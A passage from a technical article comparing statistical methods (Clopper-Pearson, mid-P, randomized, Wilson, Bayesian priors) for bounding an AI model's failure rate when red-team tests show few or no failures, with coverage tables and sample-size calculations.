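Stevens's method is exact because it is equivalent to choosing a point uniformly at random on a line from 0 to 1. The possible failure counts divide this line into segments, in order from zero failures, and each segment is as long as its count's probability at the true rate. The test result determines the segment, each with probability equal to its length, and U determines the point within it, so the point is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. A one-sided bound is false when the point lies below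 α, which happens with probability exactly α. Clopper-Pearson instead always uses the right-hand end of the segment, and mid-P always uses the middle.

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 0.9%. With 300 trials, 6.64% of tests have no failures, so the first segment runs from 0 to 0.0664. Its right-hand end is above 0.05, so the Clopper-Pearson bound is never false. Its midpoint, 0.0332, is below 0.05, so the mid-P bound is false after every test without a failure, or 6.64% of the time. Stevens's bound is false after such a test only if U is below 0.753, so it is false exactly 5% of the time.

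The two-sided version is also exact. In *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, Kabaila (2013) derives it by adding U to the count and treating the sum as a continuous measurement. Each limit then misses the true rate with probability exactly α/2, for every true rate, and the interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

### Why evaluators rarely report randomized or fuzzy intervals

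Besides the disagreement between evaluators with identical data, Kabaila raises two other objections to Stevens's method. The first is that U has nothing to do with the question under study. The second is that a statistician who takes the drawn value of U as given is again making an inference from the count alone, and so loses exact coverage. In Thulin's example of 40 successes in 200 trials, the draw moves the upper limit by at most 0.5 percentage points, less than 5% of the interval's average length. Bootstrap intervals also depend on random draws, but more computing time can make their variation as small as the user likes. Thulin points out that the variation in Stevens's interval can't be reduced this way, because each data set gets only one draw.

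The problem is far worse when there are no failures. With 300 trials, the one-sided 95% bound is 1 − (0.05/U)^(1/300), which equals 0.99% if U is 1, 0.76% if U is 0.5 and 0.23% if U is 0.1. If U is 0.05 or less, the method rejects every possible rate, including zero, and the evaluator has no bound to report. This would happen in one in twenty tests without failures. Agresti and Gottard describe the opposite problem with the two-sided 95% interval, whose lower limit is above zero if U is above 0.975, even though the test found no failures.

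A developer could also draw repeatedly until U was small. Kabaila considers a safeguard in which a reputable organization's website would issue one random number per project and list it permanently. This would prevent repeated draws, but the interval would still depend on the number drawn.

E. L. Korn suggested in 1987 deriving the random number from the order of the results, so that everyone with the same records would get the same interval. With one failure in 300 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 1.00% if the first prompt caused the failure and 1.57% if the last one did. But the order of the prompts is usually unrelated to the failure rate, and Thulin notes that an evaluator who read the list backward could get a different interval. If there are no failures, the method leaves the upper bound at the Clopper-Pearson value, because 300 identical outcomes have only one order.

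In 2005, Charles Geyer and Glen Meeden proposed skipping the random draw and reporting, for each candidate rate, the share of possible draws whose interval would contain that rate. They called this a fuzzy confidence interval. Notes from the University of Minnesota describe its graph as like that of an ordinary interval, but with sloping sides instead of vertical ones. For the one-sided 95% bound after 300 trials without a failure, the share is 95% at a rate of zero, 78% at 0.5%, 50% at 0.76% and 25% at 0.9%, and it reaches zero at 0.99%. The mid-P bound is the rate at which the share is 50%.

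A fuzzy interval requires no random draw, and its coverage is exact when averaged over the draws a randomized interval could use. But it is a curve, so a reader who needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold still has to decide how to read it. Felix, Garcia and Sousa (2026), in *FRCI*, say randomized intervals are rare because they are unintuitive to interpret and awkward to compute, and fuzzy intervals are rare because there is little ready-made software, which their R package is meant to supply. Agresti and Gottard (2007), in *Nonconservative exact small-sample inference for discrete data*, think most scientists would find fuzzy inference unsuitable and recommend the mid-P method instead.

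### The worst case for an upper bound

Replacing U with one half removes the randomness, but the coverage is no longer exact. To find how far coverage can fall, let M(x) be the one-sided mid-P bound after x failures. The mid-P value is the average of two ordinary tail probabilities, P(X ≤ x − 1) and P(X ≤ x). Both fall as the candidate rate rises, so M(x) is below the true rate p exactly when the mid-P value at p is less than α. The mid-P value also grows with x, so, as with the Clopper-Pearson bound, the counts that give a false bound run from 0 up to some largest count k.

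The probability of a false bound is therefore the full tail P(X ≤ k), which is at most twice the mid-P value for k:

P(X ≤ k) = P(X < k) + P(X = k) ≤ 2P(X < k) + P(X = k) = 2 × [P(X < k) + ½ P(X = k)] < 2α

The last step holds because k itself gives a false bound, so its mid-P value is below α. So a 95% mid-P upper bound is false in fewer than 10% of tests, whatever the true rate and the number of trials.

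The two sides of the "≤" differ by P(X < k), the probability of fewer than k failures. This is zero only when k is 0, so the error can approach 2α only at rates where zero failures is the only result that gives a false bound. After zero failures, the mid-P equation is ½(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so the bound is M(0) = 1 − (2α)^(1/n). At a true rate just above M(0), almost 10% of tests have no failures, and each of them gives a bound slightly below the true rate.

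With 300 trials, coverage follows a saw-tooth like that of the Clopper-Pearson bound, but the drops go below 95%:

| True failure rate p | Counts that give a false bound | Coverage | Where coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.76% | None | 100% | Nowhere |
| 0.76% to 1.36% | 0 | 90.0% at the start, rising to 98.4% | 0.76% to 0.99% |
| 1.36% to 1.88% | 0 and 1 | 91.6% at the start, rising to 97.8% | 1.36% to 1.57% |
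| 1.88% to 2.37% | 0, 1 and 2 | 92.2% at the start, rising to 97.4% | 1.88% to 2.08% |

Coverage averages 95.4% for true failure rates between 0.76% and 1.36%, and 95.3% for rates between 1.36% and 1.88%. The stretches below 95% begin at the mid-P upper bound for 0, 1 or 2 failures and end at the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for the same count. When the true rate lies between those two bounds, the mid-P interval for that count excludes it, but guaranteeing 95% coverage would require including it.

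In the first of these stretches, false bounds are frequent but only slightly too low. A model with a true rate of 0.8% passes 300 trials without a failure 9% of the time, and the evaluator then reports a bound of 0.76%, which is 0.04 percentage points too low. For any true rate in this stretch, a false bound is at most 0.23 points too low. The bound can be further off at higher true rates, but this happens less often because a test without failures is less likely.

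With more trials, the worst-case coverage occurs at a lower true failure rate but is no better. For example, coverage with 3,000 trials falls to 90% when the true rate is just above 0.077%. A developer that runs more trials as its models improve may therefore stay near the worst case.

Doubling the mid-P value restores the guarantee. According to Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues, Xiao-Li Meng showed in 1994 that a broad class of quantities, including mid-P values, is at or below α with probability at most 2α. Wang's results also imply that twice a mid-P value is a valid P-value. An evaluator could compute a 97.5% mid-P bound and report it as a 95% bound with guaranteed coverage. After zero failures in 300 trials, this gives 0.99%, the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound. After 3 failures it gives 2.70%, higher than the Clopper-Pearson bound of 2.56%, so the correction has no advantage over Clopper-Pearson.

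### The two-sided interval

A two-sided 95% mid-P interval allows 2.5% in each tail. By the same proof, each limit is wrong less than 5% of the time, so coverage can't fall below 90%. With 300 trials it doesn't fall quite that far, because the two limits don't reach their highest error rates at the same true failure rate.

At very low rates, the two-sided interval even keeps its stated level. Its upper limit after zero failures is 0.99%, so for a true rate below that figure no upper limit can be too low. Only the lower limit can be wrong, and it is wrong less than 5% of the time. The half of α that the Clopper-Pearson interval leaves unused in this region pays for the mid-P interval's excess error on the other side. Just above 0.99%, that protection ends:

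| True failure rate p | Clopper-Pearson coverage | Mid-P coverage | Counts whose mid-P interval contains p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0 to 4 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 91.8% | 1 to 6 |

At a true rate of 1%, 4.9% of tests find no failures, and their upper limit falls below the true rate. Another 3.3% find 7 or more failures, and their lower limit falls above it. The interval therefore misses the true rate in 8.2% of tests. Coverage stays near 91.8%, its lowest value at any true rate, until the true rate reaches 1.03%. At that point the interval for 7 failures begins to contain the true rate, and coverage jumps to 94.2%.

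A safety evaluator cares more about the upper limit than about total coverage. On its own, the mid-P upper limit is guaranteed to hold at least 95% of the time, compared with at least 97.5% for the Clopper-Pearson limit. When the true failure rate is just above 0.99%, the mid-P upper limit falls below it almost 5% of the time.

### What the comparisons found

Armitage and Berry base their case for the mid-P value on how researchers use evidence, and do not survey its coverage. They argue that a single study rarely stands alone, and that the mid-P value suits combining studies because its average is one half. They recommend reporting both the ordinary P-value and the mid-P value, with more emphasis on the mid-P value. Their textbook example also shows that a test can stay well below its allowed error rate even when it counts only half the probability of the observed result. With ten trials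 and a hypothesized rate of 50%, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis after 0, 1, 9 or 10 successes, which happens 2.2% of the time if the hypothesis is true. The mid-P test rejects it after the same counts, because the mid-P value for 2 successes is 6.55%. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) reports that a 1995 review by Berry and Armitage also suggested mid-P intervals for combining several studies.

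Agresti and Gottard directly calculated the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for every number of trials from 5 to 200, averaging over all true rates from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The Clopper-Pearson average was well above 95% even for moderately large tests, while the mid-P average was only slightly above it. At a fixed true rate of 50%, mid-P coverage fluctuated around 95% as the number of trials changed. Agresti and Gottard call the mid-P method excellent for someone who applies it to many studies with different true rates and accepts coverage slightly below the stated level at some of those rates.

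Their average is a poor guide to coverage for well-defended models, because rates below 1% receive only 1% of the weight. For the one-sided 95% bound with 300 trials, an even average over rates from 0 to 1% gives a coverage of 98.3% for mid-P and nearly 100% for Clopper-Pearson. Both figures are high because, at most of these rates, both bounds always cover the true rate. The average also does not show mid-P's drop to 90% coverage, which matters to a developer whose model has a rate near 0.8%.

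Cousins and colleagues, who write for particle physicists, object to this kind of averaging because a true rate is normally a fixed unknown number. They instead averaged over possible data in a problem where the number of trials is random, and mid-P intervals performed very well. This variation in the number of trials smooths the saw-tooth, much as Stevens's random number does. A red team that fixes 300 trials in advance has no such variation. When the number of trials is fixed and users require coverage at every rate, with a separate guarantee for each limit, they recommend Clopper-Pearson.

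The broadest comparison is *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* by Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021). They found 64 methods in a literature search, built four more by modifying existing ones, and analyzed 55 of the 68. They left out randomized and fuzzy intervals because they wanted methods that are easy to interpret and always give the same answer for the same data. Unlike most earlier reviewers, they measured the errors of the upper and lower limits separately. They argue that a total error of 5% is not reassuring if nearly all of it comes from understating the rate of harmful side effects.

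Gillibert and colleagues also let the true rate vary from one experiment to the next. In the main analysis, the odds of the event typically differed between two experiments by a factor of 1.2, roughly the difference between a failure rate of 1% and one of 1.2%. This variation averages out much of the saw-tooth. Here, each limit of the mid-P interval had an error close to the intended 2.5%. They recommend the method for almost all purposes, though an interval based on an arcsine transformation and a modified Jeffreys interval did about as well.

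The result is weakest at low event counts, which matter most in red teaming. Oscillations remained visible when the expected number of events was below 2. When the true rate varied less, by a typical factor of 1.05, they were visible below 8 expected events. In that case, the error of one mid-P limit reached 3.81%, just above the 3.75% threshold Gillibert and colleagues had set for acceptable bias. If the true rate is fixed, the upper limit's error in a test of 300 trials approaches 5% when that rate is just above 0.99%.

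Choosing mid-P over Clopper-Pearson also matters less than avoiding the worst methods. Gillibert and colleagues recalculated an interval from a medical study in which 1 of 225 patients had a serious complication. The study reported an upper limit of 1.3%, most probably from a bootstrap, whereas mid-P gives 2.2% and Clopper-Pearson 2.4%.

They make one exception to their recommendation, advising Clopper-Pearson when researchers compare an observed rate with a fixed threshold under tightly controlled conditions or in a heavily regulated field such as clinical trials. The threshold and the number of trials are then set in advance, so the saw-tooth swings in coverage don't average out. A red-team test of a few hundred prompts that a model must pass to be released fits this description closely.

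## What each method reports when no failures are observed

When no failures are observed in n trials, the equation for the upper limit on the failure rate p contains a single term, the probability (1 − p)ⁿ of seeing no failures. The Clopper-Pearson method uses all of this probability and the mid-P method uses half. At the 95% level, the result is set equal to 0.05 for a one-sided bound or 0.025 for a two-sided interval. The 95% upper limit after no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 0.76%, 0.99% or 1.22%, depending on the method and the type of interval.

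### The closed forms

With no failures in n trials, all four upper limits have the form 1 − c^(1/n), where c is the probability of seeing no failures if the true failure rate equals the limit. For Clopper-Pearson, c is the error allowance for the upper limit, which is 5% one-sided and 2.5% two-sided. For mid-P, c is twice as large, at 10% and 5%.

| 95% upper limit after no failures | Chance c of a clean run at the limit | Formula | Value at n = 300 |
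|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-P, one-sided | 10% | 1 − 0.10^(1/n) | 0.76% |
| Mid-P, two-sided | 5% | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 0.99% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 5% | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 0.99% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 2.5% | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 1.22% |

With no failures, the two-sided mid-P upper limit equals the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound for every n. A reader who sees "95%, no failures, at most 0.99%" therefore can't tell which method produced the figure. If two laboratories report 0.76% and 1.22%, a reader may think the first model is safer even though both models had no failures in the same number of trials. A report has to state the method and whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

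Switching to mid-P or dropping the lower limit reduces the two-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit from 1.22% to 0.99%, but only dropping the lower limit keeps the guarantee of 95% coverage. In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, Breitung and Maes (2015) object that the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval leaves half of its error allowance unused when no failures are observed.

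However, the evaluator has to choose the one-sided bound before the test. Suppose a red team plans a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval but switches to the one-sided bound whenever it sees no failures. If the true rate is 1%, 4.9% of tests have no failures and give a bound of 0.99%, just below the true rate. Another 1.1% have 8 or more failures and a lower limit above the true rate. Coverage is therefore 94%, below the guaranteed 95%. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object on principle to procedures that analysts apply only because the count was zero, arguing that such switching makes the merits of a method hard to assess.

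When no failures are observed, the lower limit is zero under either method. A model that never fails would always produce such a run, so the data give no reason to exclude a failure rate of zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) nonetheless lists this as a major limitation of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which returned a lower bound of zero in an experiment where no sampled output was harmful.

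After 300 trials with no failures, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99% under Clopper-Pearson and 0.76% under mid-P. The bounds differ in correctness only if the true rate lies between them, in which case only the Clopper-Pearson bound is correct. The gap is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of trials and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.23 percentage points at 300 trials. The methods lead to different decisions only when the required bound falls within this gap. For example, a developer who requires a bound below 0.8% would accept the model under mid-P but reject it under Clopper-Pearson.

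### The rule of three

When n trials produce no failures, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which equals 1 − e^(−2.996/n) because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996. For small t, 1 − e^(−t) is close to t, so the bound is about 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n. With 300 trials, the approximation gives 1.000% and the exact formula gives 0.994%. Both steps of the approximation raise the result, so 3/n is always slightly higher than the exact bound and never overstates the evidence of safety.

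James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" T. A. Louis had published a note on confidence intervals after no successes in 1981. One example in the 1983 article concerns a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent, so the report is compatible with a risk twelve times that of the old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to this example.

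Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same warning in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder in which no patient lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The rule of three gave upper limits on the rate of these complications from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such series.

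The rule of three is accurate enough for any realistic red-team test. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 trials and note that even at 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) calculate in *The First Positive* that the exact numerator at 13,000 trials is 2.9954 instead of 3. *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023) offers replacements that stay within 1.7 percentage points of the exact 95% bound, but 3/n already does so from 17 trials upward.

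The corresponding shortcuts are 3.69/n for the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, 2.30/n for the one-sided mid-P bound and 3/n for the two-sided mid-P limit. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) show in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that Clopper-Pearson is the only popular frequentist method that gives 3/n as a one-sided 95% bound.

They also reject extending the rule to treat 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. A bound on the rate limits the average number of failures, but individual runs can have more. If a model's true rate were 0.99%, the one-sided upper bound from a run of 300 with no failures, it would fail more than three times in about 35% of further runs of 300.

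The figure 3/n is not an estimate of the failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, describes it as a worst case and proposes 2/(5n) as a single best figure, which is 0.13% for 300 trials. This formula minimizes the largest expected error. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital had 2 complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%, then changed its procedure and had none in the next 125. The formula gives 0.32% for the new procedure, which the paper interprets as a reduction in risk. The data don't justify that conclusion, because if the rate were still 0.4%, 125 insertions would pass without a complication 61% of the time. A laboratory that applied the formula to a new model version could make the same mistake and report an improvement without enough evidence.

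### One failure instead of none

These limits are high for most public red-team tests because the tests are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that common sets of harmful prompts contain 100 to 500 items, and that some researchers use only 40 of them. If none of 40 prompts produces a failure, the one-sided upper bound is 7.2% with Clopper-Pearson and 5.6% with mid-P.

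If one trial fails, the limits no longer have a closed form. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the rate p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and the mid-P equation has a factor of ½ in front of the second term. For large n the solutions are approximately 4.74/n for Clopper-Pearson and 4.11/n for mid-P. The two-sided limits, with 0.025 on the right, are approximately 5.57/n and 4.93/n. These are the exact upper limits:

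| Trials | Failures | Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | Mid-P, one-sided | Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | Mid-P, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.95% | 2.28% | 3.62% | 2.95% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.66% | 4.05% | 5.45% | 4.83% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.49% | 1.14% | 1.83% | 1.49% |
| 200 | 1 | 2.35% | 2.04% | 2.75% | 2.44% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% | 0.76% | 1.22% | 0.99% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.57% | 1.36% | 1.84% | 1.63% |
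| 500 | 0 | 0.60% | 0.46% | 0.74% | 0.60% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.95% | 0.82% | 1.11% | 0.98% |

The first failure raises the one-sided bound by about 58% with Clopper-Pearson and 79% with mid-P. At 300 trials, that is an increase of roughly 0.6 percentage points under either method, while the two methods' bounds differ by only about 0.2 points. One disputed answer can therefore change the reported bound more than the choice of method does. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound and the two-sided mid-P upper limit are equal when there are no failures, but after one failure they are 1.57% and 1.63%.

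Breitung and Maes mention analysts who enter one failure when they saw none, because the calculation is easier and the result is "conservative". In the table, this raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.57%. They object that the practice treats a component with no recorded failures almost like one that has already failed, and so misdirects safety spending.

A single failure can be evidence for the lower of two failure rates. Kaur compares the probability of a result under a harmful rate and under half that rate. With 520 prompts, one failure favors 0.1% over 0.05%, but it favors 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. With 300 prompts, one failure is less than half as probable at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%.

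### How many prompts a clean result needs

An evaluator who wants a bound below a chosen rate can solve the same formulas for n. The condition 1 − c^(1/n) < p becomes

n > ln(c) / ln(1 − p)

For a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound below 1%, this is ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the test needs 299 prompts without a failure. Mid-P needs 230.

| Required upper limit | Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | Mid-P, one-sided | Clopper-Pearson, two-sided |
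|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 230 | 368 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,302 | 3,688 |

The two-sided mid-P limit needs the same number of prompts as the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. Under every method, a target failure rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many prompts. At any target, the one-sided mid-P bound needs 23% fewer prompts than the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, since the ratio of the two sample sizes is ln(0.10)/ln(0.05), or 0.77.

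Rounding can distort such figures. Bland's *Detecting a single event* says that after 350 cases without an event, we can be fairly sure the rate is below 1%. That claim comes from a table that lists the two-sided upper limit for 350 cases as 0.010. The unrounded limit is 1.05%, and it takes 368 cases to bring it below 1%.

Bland also calculates how many cases give a 90% chance of seeing at least one event when the true rate is 1%. The result is 229.1, so 230 cases are enough. The mid-P method gives the same sample size, because both calculations set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 10%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% therefore passes the 230-prompt mid-P test about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the 299-prompt test.

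Both tests are also hard on good models. A model with a true rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% requirement, but it will usually fail at least once in 299 trials. An evaluator can reduce this problem by planning a larger test that allows one failure. To keep the Clopper-Pearson bound below 1% after one failure takes 473 prompts, and mid-P takes 410. The chances of passing compare as follows:

| True failure rate | 230 prompts, no failures (mid-P) | 299 prompts, no failures (Clopper-Pearson) | 473 prompts, at most one failure (Clopper-Pearson) |
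|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79.4% | 74.1% | 91.8% |
| 0.5% | 31.6% | 22.3% | 31.5% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.96% | 0.24% | 0.08% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, the plan with 473 prompts wrongly rejects about 8% of models, compared with 26% for the plan with 299. Where prompts are cheap, this reduction in wrong rejections is worth more than the 69 prompts that mid-P saves. The evaluator must fix the plan in advance, because a team that runs 299 prompts and adds 174 more only if it sees one failure gives a bad model a second chance to pass.

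A bound below 1% also does not mean the test has distinguished a 1% failure rate from somewhat lower rates. Kaur calculates how much a run with no failures should reduce the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate. Halving those odds takes 138 prompts, and reducing them to a tenth of their initial value takes 458. The 299 prompts needed to bring the Clopper-Pearson bound below 1% reduce them to slightly less than a quarter.

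### Wilson and Jeffreys limits

Other methods give other constants. The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each candidate rate p, so after a clean run it contains every p for which p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the upper limit

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. For 300 trials it is 1.26%, slightly higher than the Clopper-Pearson limit of 1.22%. This may surprise anyone who thinks of Wilson as the shorter interval, which it is at most other counts. After a clean run it is shorter only in small tests of up to about 45 trials. The one-sided version uses 1.645, whose square is 2.71, and its bound of 0.89% lies below the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.99%. So whether Wilson or Clopper-Pearson gives the higher limit also depends on the sidedness.

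The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. After n trials with no failures, the posterior is Beta(½, n + ½), and its 95th percentile is about 1.92/n. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives almost exactly the rule-of-three bound.

| Method | One-sided 95% bound, large n | Value at n = 300 | Coverage at a true rate just above that value | Two-sided upper limit at n = 300 |
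|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.00/n | 0.99% | 95% | 1.22% |
| Uniform prior | 3.00/n | 0.99% | 94.95% | 1.22% |
| Wilson | 2.71/n | 0.89% | 93.2% | 1.26% |
| Mid-P | 2.30/n | 0.76% | 90% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.92/n | 0.64% | 85.3% | 0.83% |

The coverage column gives 1 minus the probability of observing no failures, because a run with no failures always gives a false bound at these rates. Only the Clopper-Pearson bound reaches 95% coverage, with no margin. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, calls one-sided bounds of this kind exact because their lowest coverage equals the stated level.

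The two-sided Wilson interval has a different weakness, which comes from its lower limit. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, recommend the method for nearly all sample sizes but report that at 100 trials its coverage drops to 83.8% at a true rate of about 0.2%. They trace the drop to the lower limit for one failure, which is about 0.18/n. With 300 trials this limit is 0.059%. If the true rate is just below that, the interval contains it only when a test has no failures, which happens in 83.8% of tests.

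The normal approximation can make the lower limit too high when failures are rare. For one failure in 300 trials, it puts the limit at 0.059%. If that were the true rate, 300 trials would have 0.18 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.42, so one failure would be 1.96 standard deviations above the average. Under the normal distribution, a result at least that high has a probability of 2.5%, but the actual probability of one or more failures is 16%. Clopper and Pearson's method uses the actual probability and puts the lower limit at 0.008%, about one-seventh of the normal approximation's limit.

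More trials do not help, because the rate with the lowest coverage moves toward zero as n grows and its coverage stays near 83.8%. Agresti and Coull regard the problem as minor, since at 100 trials coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of all rates between 0 and 1. But a well-defended model's rate may well be in the affected range, which with 300 trials is 0.017% to 0.059% for coverage below 95%. Agresti and Coull suggest replacing the lower limit for one failure with 0.051/n, which raises the lowest coverage to 89.5% in large samples. An evaluator who reports only an upper limit can ignore the problem, because a lower limit that is too high does not make a model look safer.

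### Why the uniform-prior interval is not the Clopper-Pearson interval

Because the uniform prior and Clopper-Pearson agree so closely after a clean run, it is easy to take them for the same method. Beyer and colleagues write that with a uniform prior for p, the confidence interval follows the Clopper-Pearson interval. This is wrong, because one beta parameter differs by one at each limit, as noted earlier:

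| | Lower limit from | Upper limit from | Upper limit after no failures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | Beta(x, n − x + 1) | Beta(x + 1, n − x) | Beta(1, n) |
| Uniform prior | Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) | Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) | Beta(1, n + 1) |

When n trials produce no failures, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is the Clopper-Pearson bound for n + 1 trials with no failures. At 300 trials, the bound is 0.990% with the uniform prior and 0.994% with Clopper-Pearson. Beyer and colleagues give an example with 75 successes in 150 trials. Their interval of 0.417 to 0.583 is the Clopper-Pearson interval; a uniform prior would give 0.421 to 0.579.

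The difference matters more at the lower end. After one failure in 300 trials, the two-sided lower limit is 0.008% with Clopper-Pearson and 0.08% with the uniform prior. At a true rate just below 0.08%, about a fifth of tests have at least one failure and therefore a lower limit above the true rate, so the uniform-prior interval has lower minimum coverage than Wilson's. An evaluator who calls a uniform-prior interval "Clopper-Pearson" therefore claims a coverage guarantee that the interval does not have.

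### The case for informative priors

The choice of a supposedly uninformative prior still affects the upper bound when there are no failures. Winkler and colleagues show this for the contrast agent and its 167 patients, using Beta(a, a) priors, which include the uniform prior (a = 1) and the Jeffreys prior (a = ½). As a decreases from 1 toward 0, the 95% upper bound falls from 1.8% to values arbitrarily close to 0. Because these priors are symmetric, each gives a 50% probability to a rate above one half, which no radiologist would believe of a contrast agent. Tuyl and colleagues prefer the uniform prior among the candidates, but Winkler and colleagues conclude that the analyst should base the prior on what is actually known.

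For the contrast agent, they suggest a prior with an average of 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and a 95% probability that the new risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgments. After 167 patients without a reaction, it gives an average risk of 0.022% and a 95% upper bound of 0.11%, one sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. When they varied the weight of the prior but kept its average at 0.15%, the upper bound never exceeded 0.4%.

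Winkler and colleagues also argue that a high bound is not cautious in every use. Their example is Casey, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one newborn in 250,000. Casey's chance of having it depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the program had observed no false positives. A rate of zero would make the disorder certain, while the rule of three's upper bound of 3/13,000 would put the chance at only 1.8%. The bound meant to be conservative therefore gave the lowest estimate of her risk. Winkler and colleagues used medical advice to set a prior of Beta(1, 999), which led to an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance of the disorder. They recommend that analysts be candid about everything they know and pass on the whole distribution,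 because a deliberately high input can distort the next calculation in either direction.

The argument is sound for a decision-maker with real prior knowledge, but weaker for a developer that wants to convince outsiders. A laboratory whose previous model had a failure rate of 0.5% might start from Beta(1, 199), a prior with that mean. If it then observes no failures in 300 trials, its 95% upper bound is 0.60%, the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound for 499 clean trials. The prior has the effect of adding 199 clean trials that were never run, and these provide no evidence about the new model if it differs from the old one in a way that matters for safety.

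The shape of the prior also affects the upper bound, and people rarely have firm views about it. For the contrast agent, a Beta(1, b) prior with the same average of 0.15% would have given an upper bound of 0.36%, more than three times the 0.11% that Winkler and colleagues obtained. Their fitted prior gives a probability of about two thirds to a risk below one in a million. This is a by-product of the beta formula, not a consequence of the two judgments they started from, and it is much of the reason their bound is low.

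Quigley and Revie raise two practical objections: experts must state their beliefs about rare events with a precision that few people can manage, and they must do so before seeing the data, since otherwise the prior already contains the result. A red team that first considers a prior after a clean run is therefore too late. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) tries to ease the first difficulty by asking experts only whether specified priors are plausible, instead of having them describe a whole distribution.

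A laboratory can avoid imposing its own prior by publishing the numbers of trials and failures next to the bound. A reader with a Beta(a, b) prior can then add the failures to a and the non-failures to b, and calculate their own upper limit in a spreadsheet.

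## Whether a safety claim needs guaranteed or average coverage

A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, while for a mid-P interval the stated 95% is closer to an average over many rates. StatsDirect's *Mid P*, a help page for a statistics program, describes the choice this way and adds that statisticians disagree about when to use mid-P. A red team's choice depends on which true rates are averaged, and on whether the bound supports a single release decision or belongs to a long series of evaluations.

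### The argument for the average

The best-known case for average coverage comes from Agresti and Coull. In statistical theory, a method is judged by its lowest coverage at any true rate. Agresti and Coull think most practitioners instead read "95%" as an average, the share of intervals that contain the true rate across many problems with different true rates. For "most applications", they therefore prefer a method whose coverage is usually close to 95% to one that never falls below 95% but typically reaches 98% or 99%, especially if the first method's intervals are also shorter.

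To compare methods, they calculated the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at each true rate and averaged it over all rates from 0 to 1, with equal weight:

| Trials | Clopper-Pearson | Mid-P | Wilson | Textbook interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 64.1% |
| 15 | 98.0% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| 30 | 97.3% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 96.5% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 92.2% |

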